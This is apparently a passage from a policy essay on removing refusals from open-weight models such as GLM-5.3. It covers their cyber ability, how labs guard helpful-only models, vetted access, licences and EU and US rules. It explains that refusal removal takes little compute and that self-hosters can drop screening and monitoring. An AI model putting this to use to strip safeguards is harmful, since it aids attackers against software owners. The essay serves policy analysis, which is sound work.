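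Open-weight models are also catching up with closed ones. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, rates the model's cyber ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. An attacker who waits half a year can therefore expect to download a model with close to the cyber ability of today's best closed model, and then remove its refusals.

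Experts disagree about what this means in practice. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. When criminals run a model themselves, no provider sees what they ask. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that security researchers are similarly concerned that automated attacks are becoming cheaper.

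On 6 October 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers can already find many of the same software flaws without the most advanced models.

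Lambert's observation is good evidence against an immediate wave of obvious attacks. It is much weaker evidence that the model adds little risk, because 39 days is a short time to plan, carry out and investigate a serious attack, and victims rarely know which model an attacker used, particularly if it ran on the attacker's own computers. Irregular's results suggest an intermediate position. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, more than any earlier open model Irregular had tested.

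Removing refusals from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b made it more useful for biology but not for cybersecurity, where it had never refused. Removing refusals adds the most risk when the model is capable, its safeguards are otherwise hard to get past, and the attacker has no good substitute. GLM-5.3 is capable, but its safeguards were already weak, so publishing its weights probably added more risk than later removing its refusals did.

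### How laboratories guard helpful-only models

Laboratories that keep helpful-only models create a similar risk. They keep them because refusals can hide dangerous abilities from the laboratories' own tests. The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to testing models without safety mechanisms such as harmlessness training, on the assumption that attackers might jailbreak a model or steal its weights. Testing a helpful-only model shows roughly what such an attacker could get.

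Anyone who stole a helpful-only model could use it immediately. Stealing the ordinary version would be almost as useful, because removing refusals takes little effort once someone has the weights, so it makes little sense to guard only the helpful-only copy. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes security measures for model weights in general, including requiring two people to approve access and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's files took up 1,000 gigabytes and only 10 gigabytes a day could leave unnoticed, copying the model without being noticed would take 100 days.

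Few people other than some outside evaluators can test the modified models. This limits misuse but also makes it hard to check whether a laboratory used them properly.

### Vetted access for security work

Security teams outside the laboratories can apply for models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive in June 2026, according to Axios. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both companies require organisations to register before using their most capable models for this work.

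Z.ai vetted users of GLM-5.3 only temporarily. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company gave selected security partners access and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. According to Baptista and Chen, the safeguards included systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. People who run the weights themselves can leave out the screening and monitoring and edit away the trained refusals, so the delay gave defenders little more than a head start.

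Vetting also has drawbacks. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues smaller security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced defensive tools too. Abliteration.ai says identity checks are a poor way to tell legitimate use from abuse. That is partly right, because a verified customer can still lie about a project. But a check gives investigators someone to question afterwards, which may deter abuse even when it doesn't reveal a customer's intentions.

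Vetted access gives people who red-team language models the abilities of a current model without the damage that editing out refusals can cause. However, a programme designed for finding software flaws may not permit writing jailbreaks against another company's chatbot. As with any closed model, the provider can also change the model or withdraw access, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

### What researchers choose to publish

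Young published the code, settings, run logs and most of the edited models from the comparison of older and newer releases, but withheld five edited versions of Gemma 2 27B. Others could probably use the public code and settings to make similar versions, so withholding the weights only adds some work for them.

Lin and colleagues faced a similar choice about what to publish. They proposed no new way to remove refusals, and they reported their findings to six hosting platforms. They also planned to publish the list of uncensored models and the program that found them. Hosting sites need such a list to moderate effectively, but anyone looking for a model to misuse could use it just as well. Sending the list privately to the platforms would have kept most of the benefit, but other researchers could not then have checked the count.

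### Licences

A licence can restrict what people do with downloaded weights, but permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 don't limit what a model is used for. Meta's Llama licences, by contrast, include a policy that prohibits some uses. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes GLM-5.3 as MIT-licensed. This appears to be wrong, since Cornelißen reports that the licence is not MIT and the model's official page, *GLM-5.3*, lists a separate licence under the model's own name. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* reports that the licence allows commercial reuse, which made a business like Abliteration.ai's possible.

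People often ignore model licences. Of the 98 uncensored models behind the websites in Lin and colleagues' study, 25 had licences that restricted commercial use, and 25 of the 52 websites broke such terms. A licence may influence an established company, which has lawyers and something to lose, but it will hardly deter an anonymous user who intends to commit a crime with the model.

### European and American rules

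The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as documenting how they made them. Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, this normally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original:

modification compute > (original training compute) / 3

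Removing refusals takes far less computation than this limit. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit would be a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴. Running 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each through the model to find its refusal direction takes about 2 × 70 billion × 100,000, or 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is about 150 million times less than the limit. An automated search might repeat this work thousands of times and still stay far below the limit.

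The test uses computing to measure how large a change is, but refusal removal has a large effect and takes little computing. Someone who abliterates a model will therefore usually take on no duties as a provider of a general-purpose model. Other laws still apply to what people do with it, and a company that builds a service on the model may have separate duties under the Act.

US federal policy requires less. In August 2026, four months after members of Congress watched NCITE demonstrate abliterated models, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework for the largest developers to give the government new models for a safety check before release. Gizmodo reports that all open-source models are exempt, that the government has not published what the check involves, and that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. Breaking into a computer system without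 permission is still a crime regardless of the model used, so a red-teamer using an agent with its refusals removed still needs the owner's consent for every system the agent attacks.
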